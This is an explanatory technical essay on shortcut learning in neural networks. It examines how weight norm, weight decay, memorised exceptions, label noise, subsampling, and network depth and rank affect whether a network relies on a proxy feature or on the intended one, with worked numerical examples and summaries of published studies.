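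*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of such cues. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. The researchers generated data from two noisy features and multiplied each by a chosen factor, so the ratio of the two factors plays the role of B. The core feature was right 90 percent of the time. They defined shortcut bias as any reliance on the other feature beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier.

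An eight-layer network preferred the stronger of two equally predictive features. When the ratio of their strengths was large enough, it preferred the stronger feature even if that feature was less predictive. In tests with a ratio of 64 and a shortcut that was right 85 percent of the time, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

Linear networks, however, showed little bias. The two-feature example gave a different result because its core and spurious features are exact multiples of each other in training, so the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them. Hermann and colleagues' features carry separate noise, and 3,200 examples are enough to determine how much weight a linear classifier should give each one. The classifier can undo a difference in strength by adjusting its weights. Nonlinear networks have more ways to fit the same examples, so a bias can have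 more influence on which solution they learn. For wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive a bias toward the stronger of two equally predictive features with ReLU units and none with linear ones. The ReLU derivation relies on approximations.

The same thing happened with images. When a circle and a square were equally informative, an image classifier relied more on the circle the larger it was. When the circle was about four times the size of the square, the classifier relied more on the circle even if the square was more predictive. In photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed parts of the background. Size works like repetition in the linear example, because more pixels carry the signal. Hermann and colleagues did not measure weight norm either, and they list no weight decay in the settings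 for their experiments with generated features.

### Preference that comes from learning speed

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, analyse a case in which theory can relate a solution's norm to which solution training reaches. Their networks have one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, and every training input x comes with its mirror image −x, the network with the largest margin for its norm is linear, so the simple solution also has the lowest norm for a given margin. Idealised gradient descent from small starting weights reaches this solution.

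Without the mirror images, the simplest function may not have the lowest norm. Lyu and colleagues prove that adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can lead training to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than the network could achieve at the same norm. This classifier therefore needs a larger norm to reach margin 1 than the best alternative does. The result is for training without weight decay, so a penalty might eventually move the network to the lower-norm function, but low norm does not explain why training first reached the simpler one.

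*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tracks when a network learns a proxy and when it learns the core feature. In one test, the core feature, which determined the label, was whether an even or odd number of ten inputs were negative. The proxy was the same kind of rule applied to four other inputs, and it agreed with the label in 90 percent of the examples. The network learned the proxy first, which delayed its learning of the core feature. The two features ended up in largely separate groups of neurons, and the proxy neurons kept their weights even after the network had learned the core feature well. A network at minimum norm would not keep weights it did not need, so what a network has learned can depend on the order of learning as well as on the final weight norm.

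Shah and colleagues found that the starting point matters too. They trained a network to use only 7-slab features, then continued training on data that also contained a linear feature. The network shifted toward the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs, whereas networks with random starting weights had relied on the linear feature alone. The lowest-norm solution is the same from either start, so weight norm alone cannot explain the difference.

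Another possible explanation for the shortcut bias is that cross-entropy favors ever larger margins. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tests this with a strong penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which in the limit amounts to training with squared error. Squared error does not reward ever larger margins, yet the shortcut bias persists, so the paper concludes that the bias toward large margins is not the only cause.

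### What happens when researchers change the weight decay

Varying λ, the strength of the norm penalty, tests the weight-norm explanation more directly than observing which features networks prefer. Shah and colleagues tried values of 0.01 and 0.0001, and the networks relied exclusively on the linear feature at both. This result does not count against the explanation. The linear feature already fitted every example and needed less weight norm than the slabs, so a stronger penalty would not favor the slabs.

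In a more informative variant of the experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it was right only 95 percent of the time, and kept every 7-slab feature perfect. The networks still ignored the slabs and scored about 95 percent on new examples. With little or no weight decay, they memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong. With decay above 0.0005, training accuracy stayed at 95 percent even after 10 million steps. Stronger decay therefore stopped the memorising, but the networks still did not use the slabs, which would have fitted every example. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where a proxy that needs little weight and makes a few errors can have a lower penalised loss than a rule that needs more weight and makes none. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict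 that more data can reverse such a choice, once avoiding the errors outweighs the added complexity, though they measure complexity by description length rather than weight norm.

Weight decay can also reduce a network's reliance on a proxy. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern to a few training images from one class. For some patterns, one to three examples out of 50,000 or more were enough for networks to start associating the pattern with that class. Networks generally learned noise spread over the whole image more easily than a small mark, as one would expect if signal strength matters. A suitable amount of weight decay weakened the association but did not eliminate it. It also improved accuracy on test images with the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

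Rarity explains the different result, because weight decay acts most strongly along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. A pattern of strength 3 that appears in 10 of 60,000 images adds only about 0.0015 to μ, the variance of the inputs along its direction. With weight decay λ = 0.1, a linear model then keeps μ/(μ + λ), or about 1.5 percent, of the weight. For a feature that is +3 or −3 in every image, μ is 9 and the model keeps almost 99 percent. Weight decay therefore removes proxies that help with few examples but has little effect on strong ones that help with nearly all of them.

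Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that shortcuts generally need more norm than the intended features. They reason that a shortcut concentrates its predictive power in a few directions, which require large weights, while a structured solution spreads it over many. The two-feature example shows that spreading the weight reduces the norm when inputs are equally strong, but that a strong enough shortcut needs only small weights. The paper is also inconsistent, because it defines shortcuts as having the higher norm but explains that training finds them first because their norm is lower.

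Truong and Truong tracked weight norm in networks trained on photographs whose coloured borders matched the label 95 percent of the time. If weight decay moved networks from using the border to using the object, accuracy on photographs without borders should have risen with moderate decay. Instead, accuracy was 58–69 percent at the weakest settings, 55–58 percent at intermediate ones and 26–44 percent at the strongest. However, they tracked each network's norm during training, which can fall without the network changing which features it uses. Testing whether the border needs less weight than the object would require finding the smallest norm at which a network can use each one.

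## Exceptions: when a shortcut plus memorised cases is cheaper

In the two-feature example, a single exception gave the core-only rule the lowest norm. That classifier had only two inputs, so it could fit the exception only by reducing the weight on the proxy. Real inputs contain much more detail. A large network can find an accidental pattern in one training picture and use it to correct the answer for that picture alone, which amounts to memorising the picture. It can then keep the proxy and use extra weight to memorise each exception. Which rule has the lower norm depends on how many exceptions each one has and how much weight it takes to memorise one.

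### What an exception costs

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) work this out for a linear classifier whose inputs are a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise inputs, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. Each example's noise inputs form a vector with squared norm σ². If there are enough noise inputs, any two examples' noise vectors are almost orthogonal, so weights along one example's noise vector hardly affect the output for any other example. To raise one example's margin by c, the classifier needs weights of length c/σ along its noise vector, which add c²/σ² to the squared weight norm.

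A simplified version of their setting gives a formula. Suppose a rule reads one feature, always +1 or −1, and gets all but k of the n training examples right. If the feature has weight s, it contributes s to the margin of the examples it gets right and −s to the margin of the exceptions. To bring every margin up to 1, memorisation has to add 1 + s for each exception and, if s is below 1, another 1 − s for each of the other examples. The lowest weight norm is therefore

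min over s of s² + [k(1 + s)² + (n − k) max(0, 1 − s)²]/σ².

With n = 1,000 and σ² = 100, a proxy with 10 exceptions has its lowest norm, about 1.27, at s ≈ 0.89. The feature accounts for 0.79 of this, the exceptions for 0.36, and making up the shortfall in the other 990 margins for 0.12. An intended rule with 50 exceptions has a minimum norm of about 2.64.

An intended rule can have exceptions because people mislabel data. Suppose all 50 exceptions are labelling mistakes and the proxy matches the mistaken labels, like the reporter that predicts what a human would believe. The table compares three ways of treating these examples.

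| Treatment of the 50 mistakes | Exceptions to intended rule | Exceptions to proxy | Norm, intended rule | Norm, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 50 | 10 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| Delete them | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Correct the labels | 0 | 60 | 0.91 | 2.96 |

Every row uses the same network and the same two rules, but the order of the norms reverses once the mistakes are gone. Correcting the labels makes the gap between the norms much larger than deleting the examples does, because each corrected example becomes a new exception to the proxy.

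The lowest-norm classifier overall is again a blend. With the mistakes left in, it gets 0.66 of its margin from the proxy and 0.29 from the core feature, and its norm is 0.93. When the two features disagree on a new example, it follows the proxy.

Signal strength also matters. If the proxy is three times as strong as the core feature, the first term of its squared norm falls from s² to s²/9. With 10 exceptions, the proxy's squared norm is then about 0.50, compared with 0.91 for an intended rule with no exceptions, and it stays lower with up to 20 exceptions.

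### A clean proxy against a noisy core feature

Sagawa and colleagues show that the intended rule can require a high weight norm even without faulty labels. In their setting, the core feature is the label plus random noise at least as large as the signal. The spurious feature has almost no noise and agrees with the label in all but a small minority of examples. They compare two kinds of classifier that fit all the training data with a margin of at least 1.

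Their first proposition concerns classifiers that ignore the core feature. With high probability, at least one of these has a weight norm no greater than

γ₁² + γ₂ n_min/σ²,

where n_min is the number of minority examples and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The proof constructs it by giving the spurious feature a weight of 1.3125. Since noise moves that feature by at most 0.2 from +1 or −1, every majority example has a margin of about 1.05 or more. A minority example may start as low as −1.575, so the classifier memorises each of them by adding 2.61. The total comes to about 1.7 + 6.8 n_min/σ², however many majority examples there are.

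The second proposition gives a lower bound of γ₃n/σ² on the norm of any classifier that ignores the spurious feature, where n is the size of the whole training set and γ₃ is another constant. If the noise in the core feature has a variance of 1, the feature has the wrong sign in about 16 percent of examples, and putting more weight on it pushes those examples further wrong. The classifier therefore has to memorise at least this share of the data, across both the majority and the minority. In the smallest dataset that the main theorem allows, with 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, it has to memorise about 32,000 examples instead of the 100 minority ones.

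The lowest-norm classifier can use both features, so comparing the two extremes doesn't show what it does. The proof of the main theorem starts from the fact that this classifier's norm can be no higher than that of the classifier constructed for the first proposition, which limits how much it can memorise. Sagawa and colleagues show that it substantially memorises at most one in 200 majority examples. A classifier that made little use of the spurious feature would have to memorise many more, so the lowest-norm classifier must rely heavily on that feature, and it gets most new minority examples wrong.

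The result concerns worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among the groups formed by each combination of label and spurious attribute. With enough noise inputs, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. Without noise inputs, the classifier cannot memorise, and its worst-group error falls below 1/4 in a matching case with unlimited data if training gives every group equal importance. A classifier that used only the core feature would have an error of about 16 percent in every group.

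The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, an extreme ratio. Simulations with 3,000 examples, a tenth of them in the minority, gave a milder version of the same result. Worst-group error rose from a low of 28.5 percent to about 55 percent as the model grew. The largest models did best when the groups were the same size, or when the researchers replaced the spurious signal with noise.

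### Faces and birds

Sagawa and colleagues also tested image classifiers on two datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Gender is the spurious attribute, since few of the blond people are men. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The researchers trained models of different sizes with a reweighted loss, which counts each group equally regardless of its size.

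On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4 percent on the training data and 25.6 percent on new images. The largest networks fitted every training image, including all the blond men, but their worst-group error on new images was above 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent on new images, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4 percent. On both datasets, average error fell as the models grew.

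Perfect accuracy on minority examples in training and poor accuracy on new ones are what a proxy plus memorised exceptions would produce. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, a later study of deep networks, attributes the same pattern to memorisation by a small portion of neurons. But Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of their image models and did not measure the norms of rival solutions, so the link between these results and weight norm rests on the linear theory. They add that a model might also favour the proxy because the rule that uses the core feature is complex and needs a high norm, even if that feature has no noise.

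Later tests show that size alone does not worsen performance on the worst-off group. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), Pham, Chan and colleagues varied the width and depth of image and language models trained without group information. Larger models never did worse on the worst-off group, and larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and on a language task. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) finds, in a theoretical regression model, that increasing size generally improves or stabilises performance on the minority.

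These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Without reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA models had worst-group errors above 50 percent at every size, and their Waterbirds models had errors of about 44 percent, so larger models could not do much worse. Reweighting helped the small models because they could reduce errors in one group only by making more in another. A model large enough to fit every example has no such tradeoff, and reweighting, like duplicating examples, does not change which fit has the lowest norm.

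### Random label errors

The 50 mistakes in the worked example all matched the proxy. Random mistakes have a different effect, because they create exceptions to both rules. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse this case for linear classifiers with enough noise inputs to memorise. If the proxy matches the true label in a fraction γ of n examples, and a random fraction η of the labels are then flipped, the intended rule has about ηn exceptions. The proxy has more, and the difference is

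n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

With 1,000 examples and a proxy that is right 99 percent of the time, the intended rule has 10 fewer exceptions than the proxy when every label is correct, and 5 fewer when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Random errors shrink this difference but can't reverse it. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the proxy has the lower norm if its feature saves at least as much weight as the difference in exceptions times the average weight needed to memorise one.

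They also measured the norms, which few studies of shortcuts do. They trained one classifier on the core and noise inputs (the intended classifier) and another on the spurious and noise inputs (the spurious classifier), using 1,000 examples and 3,000 noise inputs. With clean labels, the intended classifier had the lower norm. As they added label errors, the spurious classifier came to have the lower norm, and a classifier trained on all the inputs moved closer to it.

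The evidence is less clear on real images. Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.5 to 64.6 percent on a version of Waterbirds and from 71.7 to 65.4 percent on a version of CelebA. But label errors can harm accuracy in other ways, and training methods that had resisted memorising in a synthetic test did not reliably do better on these datasets. Qiao and Low suspect that the condition in their theorem often fails outside synthetic data. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to recognise than hair colour, and if so, using it as a proxy would not reduce the weight norm.

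### When the core feature is never wrong

Nagarajan and colleagues consider tasks where the core features always determine the label and every label is correct. The intended rule then has no exceptions, but it can still need a larger norm than a proxy because some examples are harder to classify than others. Adding a training example never lowers the smallest norm that fits the data. In their experiments, that norm kept rising as they added examples, both for linear classifiers trained on 50,000 random features of handwritten digits and for similar classifiers trained on small photographs. They don't prove that this must happen, but suspect that it does because larger datasets contain more rare and difficult examples.

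For neural networks, where a margin is harder to define, they measured the weights' distance from their starting values instead of the weight norm. This distance also grew with the size of the dataset, although on the photographs it levelled off when the learning rate decreased during training.

Suppose the proxy is a single input of +1 or −1 that matches the label for most examples. Let w_all be the lowest-norm weights on the core features that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and w_min the lowest-norm weights that do so for the minority alone. A classifier can put a weight of 1 on the proxy, which handles the majority, and use 2w_min to overrule the proxy on the minority. As long as w_min leaves no majority example on the wrong side of zero, every margin is at least 1, and the total norm is

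1 + 4‖w_min‖².

If ‖w_min‖² = 1 and ‖w_all‖² = 9, this comes to 5, against 9 for the intended rule. ‖w_min‖² can be much smaller than ‖w_all‖² because the minority has few examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. The classifier doesn't have to memorise anything, since w_min may be a crude version of the intended rule that is good enough for those few examples.

Their theorem on max-margin classifiers bounds the weight on the proxy, w_sp. With r as the ratio of the two lengths, ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, it states informally that

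1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the proxy's weight is at least 0.6. When the proxy flips on a new example, the margin falls by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example that started with a margin of 1. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. The full version adds small correction terms, which vanish when the proxy is strong or the intended rule needs a large norm. Its lower bound also uses a stricter form of w_min that keeps the majority on the correct side.

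The same reasoning may apply to nonlinear networks. Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on small photographs so that the colour matched the class in half of the training images. Accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when the colour no longer matched the class at test time. They attribute this to the extra norm the network needs to fit more photographs, though they acknowledge that gradient descent probably contributes separately.

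#### Memorising with fewer weights than examples

Even a model with fewer weights than training examples can learn a proxy and memorise the exceptions instead of learning the intended rule. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label. Another was ten times as strong but matched the label only 90 percent of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40 percent on new data in which the strong input was usually wrong.

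With so few noise inputs, the examples' noise lists overlap, so memorising one example disturbs the others. Puli and colleagues show why this disturbance can be tolerable. If the classifier builds its noise weights from the exceptions' own noise, the benefit to each exception grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d, but the disturbance to other examples grows only in proportion to √d. They prove that the max-margin classifier takes more of its margin from the proxy than from the perfect core feature when exceptions are rare enough, noise inputs are numerous enough and the proxy is strong enough.

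#### Keeping a proxy that costs more

A trained classifier can rely on a proxy even when the intended rule has the lowest norm, as one did on the four-point dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause statistical skew, which means the proxy agrees with the label in more than half of the examples.

For tasks with perfect core features and no geometric skew, they prove how the proxy's slow decline depends on p, the fraction of examples in which it agrees. After training time t, the proxy's contribution relative to that of the core features is at most of order ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t. This bound is zero at p = 0.5 and roughly doubles from 2.2/ln t at p = 0.9 to 4.6/ln t at p = 0.99.

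### Throwing away majority examples

If the intended rule needs a high weight norm because it must fit a large majority, deleting much of the majority should lower that norm. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling, deleting examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one. This left 3.4 percent of the CelebA training set and 4.6 percent of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the best reweighted network trained on the full set. Its average error was about the same, at 11.1 percent. After subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group error on both datasets.

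The exception formula gives a similar reversal. On the full 1,000 examples, an intended rule with 50 exceptions has about twice the norm of the proxy with 10. If we keep only the proxy's 10 exceptions and 10 of the other examples, the proxy is right exactly half the time. The lowest-norm fit available with the proxy then gives it no weight and memorises all 20 examples, for a norm of 0.20. An intended rule with one exception among the 20 has a norm of 0.17.

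Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give an explanation that doesn't involve memorising. A max-margin classifier depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, and a large group is likely to contain more extreme examples. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is typically about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. The extreme examples of a large majority therefore tend to lie closer to the boundary than those of a small minority, and the classifier tilts toward the spurious feature to widen the margin. For bell-curve data with a large enough imbalance, they prove that subsampling lowers the worst-group error. For data with a hard limit, such as a uniform distribution, the extremes of all large groups lie about equally far out, and the classifier converges to the intended rule without subsampling.

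They also retrained the last layer of a network on subsampled data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 63 to 88 percent on Waterbirds and from 36 to 83 percent on CelebA. The gains were nearly as large when they reduced the network's output to four numbers per image before retraining. A linear classifier with four inputs has very little capacity to memorise, so memorisation in the last layer can't account for most of the improvement. The four numbers had long-tailed distributions, as their explanation requires.

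### Raising the weight decay

Stronger weight decay raises the penalty for memorising an example relative to the penalty for getting it wrong. Whether this helps the intended rule depends on how much the exceptions count in the loss. Suppose the proxy has a weight of 1 and the network leaves the proxy's 10 exceptions unfitted. Each exception falls 2 short of the required margin, which adds 0.02 to the average loss over 1,000 examples. If training gives these exceptions half of the total importance, the same shortfall adds 1.

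Sagawa and colleagues' results follow this pattern. With reweighting, raising the weight decay λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 substantially lowered the worst-group error of large networks on CelebA, and similar increases helped on Waterbirds and synthetic data. The models no longer fitted all their training examples, and their average error rose. Without reweighting, strong decay did not lower worst-group error and sometimes raised it. Models trained on subsampled data did well at most settings.

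Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that a norm penalty can increase reliance on a proxy when training has no reweighting. In their linear regression setting, the label depends only on the core features and noise. With more examples than input dimensions and no penalty, the expected reliance on the spurious features is zero. This reliance rises with the penalty over a range that includes the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error. A developer who tunes weight decay for ordinary accuracy would therefore choose a value at which slightly stronger decay increases reliance on the proxy.

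An example with two inputs shows why. Suppose the label equals the core feature, the spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and both features have a variance of 1. If the loss is half the squared error and there is plenty of data, the best weights without decay are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. With weight decay, they become about 0.73 and 0.23 at λ = 0.1, and about 0.37 and 0.28 at λ = 1. Splitting the weight between two similar inputs lowers the norm, as it did for the half-and-half rule with the cows, and the stronger the penalty, the more prediction error a lower norm can offset.

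Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 percentage points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay in ordinary training. The best run used large values of both. They suggest that these settings make training too unstable to keep enlarging the margins, so the minority and majority margins end up more similar.

They then tried to produce equal margins directly. A rule based on a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, whereas a proxy gives larger margins to the examples it classifies correctly than to its exceptions. They prove that, in their linear task with fewer inputs than examples, any classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature. On real data, they used losses that penalise overly large margins. The best of these raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8 to 80.5 percent on Waterbirds and from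 72.8 to 82.8 percent on CelebA, with weight decay tuned for every method.

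## Rank and depth: when a proxy with fewer factors is cheaper

Most of the weight norms calculated so far are for networks with one or two layers of weights. Adding layers can change which of two functions needs less weight, even if both fit the training data equally well. In a deep network, the norm depends less on the size of a function's outputs and more on how many independent numbers the network must pass from layer to layer. A proxy that needs fewer of these numbers than the intended objective can therefore end up with the lower norm as layers are added.

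### Filling in a table

Suppose a network has to complete a 2 by 2 table. The top row is 1 and 0.5, and the bottom row is a hidden entry followed by 1. The designer wants the hidden entry to be 0, but the known entries also allow other values. A proxy fills in 2, which makes the bottom row twice the top row, so the table has rank 1. With 0 instead, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the table has rank 2.

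A table like this is also a matrix, a linear function that turns two inputs into two outputs. Its singular values measure how much it stretches inputs along two perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values above zero. The intended table has rank 2, with singular values of 1.28 and 0.78, and the proxy has rank 1, with singular values of 2.5 and 0.

A linear network of depth L multiplies L weight matrices together, with no nonlinear functions between them. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in $L_2$-regularized linear DNNs*, give the representation cost of a matrix A with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on:

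R(A; L) = L × (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …).

The exponent comes from each layer stretching by the same factor. The sum of squared weights needed to stretch a direction by s is smallest when each of the L layers stretches it by s^(1/L), which makes the sum L × s^(2/L).

| Depth | Hidden entry 0 (intended) | Hidden entry 0.5 | Hidden entry 2 (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.12 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.08 | 5.82 | 5.53 |
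| 10 | 20.02 | 19.55 | 12.01 |

At depth 2, the minimum squared weight norm is twice the sum of the singular values. It is lower for the intended table than for the proxy, but lowest when the filling is 0.5, which gives neither table. At depth 3, the proxy has the lowest norm of all possible fillings. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for any s above zero, so the minimum squared norm of a very deep linear network is about L times the number of nonzero singular values.

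### One-way jumps to lower rank

In linear networks deeper than two layers, the penalised loss can have several local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves) with different ranks. Wang and Jacot prove that, with small enough weight decay and a small enough learning rate, SGD always has some chance of jumping from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but no chance of jumping back.

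The jumps go one way because the gradient from the data is weak when a singular value is small. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of all the other layers, which are also small in that direction. Weight decay shrinks the weights at the same proportional rate whatever their size, so below some size it outweighs the gradient and the singular value falls to zero.

A jump may require SGD to draw entries from only one column of the table for long enough that weight decay erases the other column. The proof shows that this happens with probability at least (½)^T, where T is roughly 1/(λη). With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate η of 0.2, T is about 50, and this lower bound is about one in 10¹⁵. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average wait can be "absurdly large". Practical training also shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass, which limits how long SGD can draw from only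 one column.

Jumps can happen much sooner than the proof guarantees. Wang and Jacot trained a depth-3 network at those settings on a table with known entries of 1, 0.25 and 1, where only a hidden entry of 4 gives rank 1. The network jumped at around step 2,000. They also copied the network at various times and finished training the copies with weaker decay and a lower learning rate. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the 4. When they replaced the 0.25 with 0.1, none of five depth-3 networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five depth-4 networks did.

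In the first of these experiments, the jump led to a solution that needs more weight. By the formula above, the weight needed at depth 3 is 7.87 for a hidden entry of 4 and 5.93 for a hidden entry of 0.5. The rank-1 table does not need the least weight until depth 5. SGD can therefore favour low rank more strongly than a ranking by weight norm predicts. Wang and Jacot likewise conclude that the chance of reaching a minimum depends on its rank rather than its loss.

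### Rank in nonlinear networks

Jacot uses two definitions of rank for nonlinear functions, because a ReLU network does not compute a single matrix. The Jacobian rank is the largest number, over all inputs, of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k such that one function can compress the input to k numbers and a second function can compute the output from them. A function that gives a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit has two outputs but a rank of 1 by either definition.

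The two ranks can differ. Jacot gives a function that maps every point in a plane onto two lines crossing in an X. Near almost any input, the output varies along only one line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But a single number can't continuously represent every position on the X, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

Jacot proves that as a ReLU network gets deeper, R/L approaches a value that is at least the function's Jacobian rank and at most its bottleneck rank, k. The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers compress the input to k numbers, whose middle layers copy those numbers unchanged, and whose last few layers compute the output. Each copying layer needs k weights of about 1, so it adds about k to the norm. In a very deep network, nearly all of the norm comes from these layers. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

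Ongie and Parhi prove a related lower bound that holds at every depth. If a function stretches small changes in its input along k independent directions, and the k stretching factors multiply to P, then R is at least kL × P^(2/(kL)). For the intended table, k is 2 and P is 1, so even a ReLU network needs a norm of at least 2L.

#### The price of steepness

Many functions have the same rank, and some are much more complicated than others. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, adds correction terms that distinguish them:

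R(f; L) = L × R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f) + R⁽²⁾(f)/L + …

R⁽⁰⁾, the rank-like quantity, is the limit of R/L as the depth L grows. R⁽¹⁾ measures irregularity and does not grow with depth. Where the Jacobian has rank R⁽⁰⁾, R⁽¹⁾ is at least twice the natural logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's nonzero singular values, so it is larger for steep functions.

For linear networks the terms are exact. With L layers, the first two add up to 2L for the intended table and L + 1.83 for the proxy. The proxy's larger outputs add 1.83 once, but each layer adds about 1 less than it does for the intended table.

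The same trade-off applies to nonlinear functions. Ignoring the terms that shrink with depth, a proxy of lower rank is cheaper than the intended function if

L × (rank of intended − rank of proxy) > R⁽¹⁾ of proxy − R⁽¹⁾ of intended.

If the intended function has rank 3, the proxy has rank 2 and the proxy's R⁽¹⁾ is higher by 20, the proxy has a lower weight norm only in networks deeper than about 20 layers.

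### Fitting the data with too low a rank

A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It sends each training input to its own point on a line, then bends the line so that it passes through all the required outputs. Jacot uses this to show that R/L is at most 1 + C/L at the minimum of the penalised loss, where C depends on the training data. In a deep enough network, the function with the lowest penalised loss therefore has rank approximately 1, even if the function that generated the data has a higher rank. If the designer wanted the generating function, this low-rank function is a proxy.

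Jacot illustrates the effect with a task that sorts points in a plane into four classes. Two-layer networks learned boundaries that met in places where three classes touched. Nine-layer networks learned boundaries that never met, as if the four classes lay in order along a line. Removing the norm penalty made little difference, which Jacot attributes to cross-entropy having a similar bias.

More data increases the weight norm of a low-rank fit. If the true function has rank k, its outputs spread out in k dimensions, and a rank-1 function has to pass through all of them along a single curve, which gets longer and steeper as outputs are added. According to Jacot, the rank-1 function's R⁽¹⁾ grows like 2(1 − 1/k) × ln N with the number of examples N, while the true function's norm stays the same. For k = 2, a thousand times more data adds about 7 to the rank-1 function's norm, so the network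 has to be about 7 layers deeper before the rank-1 function has the lower norm.

In practice, Jacot never saw gradient descent reach a solution that fitted the data with too low a rank. A 13-layer network learned a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs from 500 examples, and its middle layers carried about four dimensions. In later tests on data with a best rank of 2, deeper networks learned solutions of lower rank. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero. Solutions with too high a rank were common. One possible explanation is that very steep functions correspond to narrow minima, which gradient descent tends to step over. If so, the theorem about very deep networks describes a minimum that training rarely finds.

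Networks may also favour low rank because of the order in which they learn. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that networks starting from very small weights first move toward a function with a bottleneck rank of 1. It conjectures that the rank then rises step by step. If so, a network could fit its data with a low-rank proxy before it reached the intended function, even without weight decay.

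### Do proxies have lower rank?

Even if lower-rank functions have lower weight norm, a proxy has a lower norm than the intended function only if it also has lower rank, which the theory does not guarantee. If the designer of the table had wanted the hidden entry to be 2, then by the same arithmetic the intended function would have a lower norm at depth 3 than the proxy, which would fill in 0.

Some proxies depend on more factors than the intended function. Suppose a network should read one thermometer and report its temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A proxy takes the Fahrenheit figure from a second thermometer, which always agreed with the first in training. When the thermometers disagree, the proxy has to carry both readings, while the intended function needs only one. Jacot makes a similar point about symmetry, that a function has low bottleneck rank if its output stays the same under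 many changes to its input. A designer who wants a model to ignore irrelevant changes wants such a function.

Low rank can also produce behaviour that a designer wants. Jacot trained deep networks to reproduce their inputs. If the data vary in only k ways, a rank-k network has to discard any other variation, which includes most random noise. A deep network trained on handwritten digits cleaned up noisy digits.

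Rank can't exceed the number of outputs, so it doesn't distinguish between rules that give a single yes-or-no score. A network that distinguishes cows from camels with one output has a rank of at most 1 whether it uses shape, background or both. Even a rule that depends on twenty factors can have rank 1, because the first layers can combine them into one score and the later layers only have to copy it. Rank measures how many separate numbers the output requires, which may be far fewer than the number of factors the rule uses.

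In the XOR task from earlier, the core rule and its proxy both have rank 1, so the weight each needs, divided by depth, approaches the same limit as depth grows. Rank therefore can't explain why the proxy needed less weight in a network with one hidden layer.

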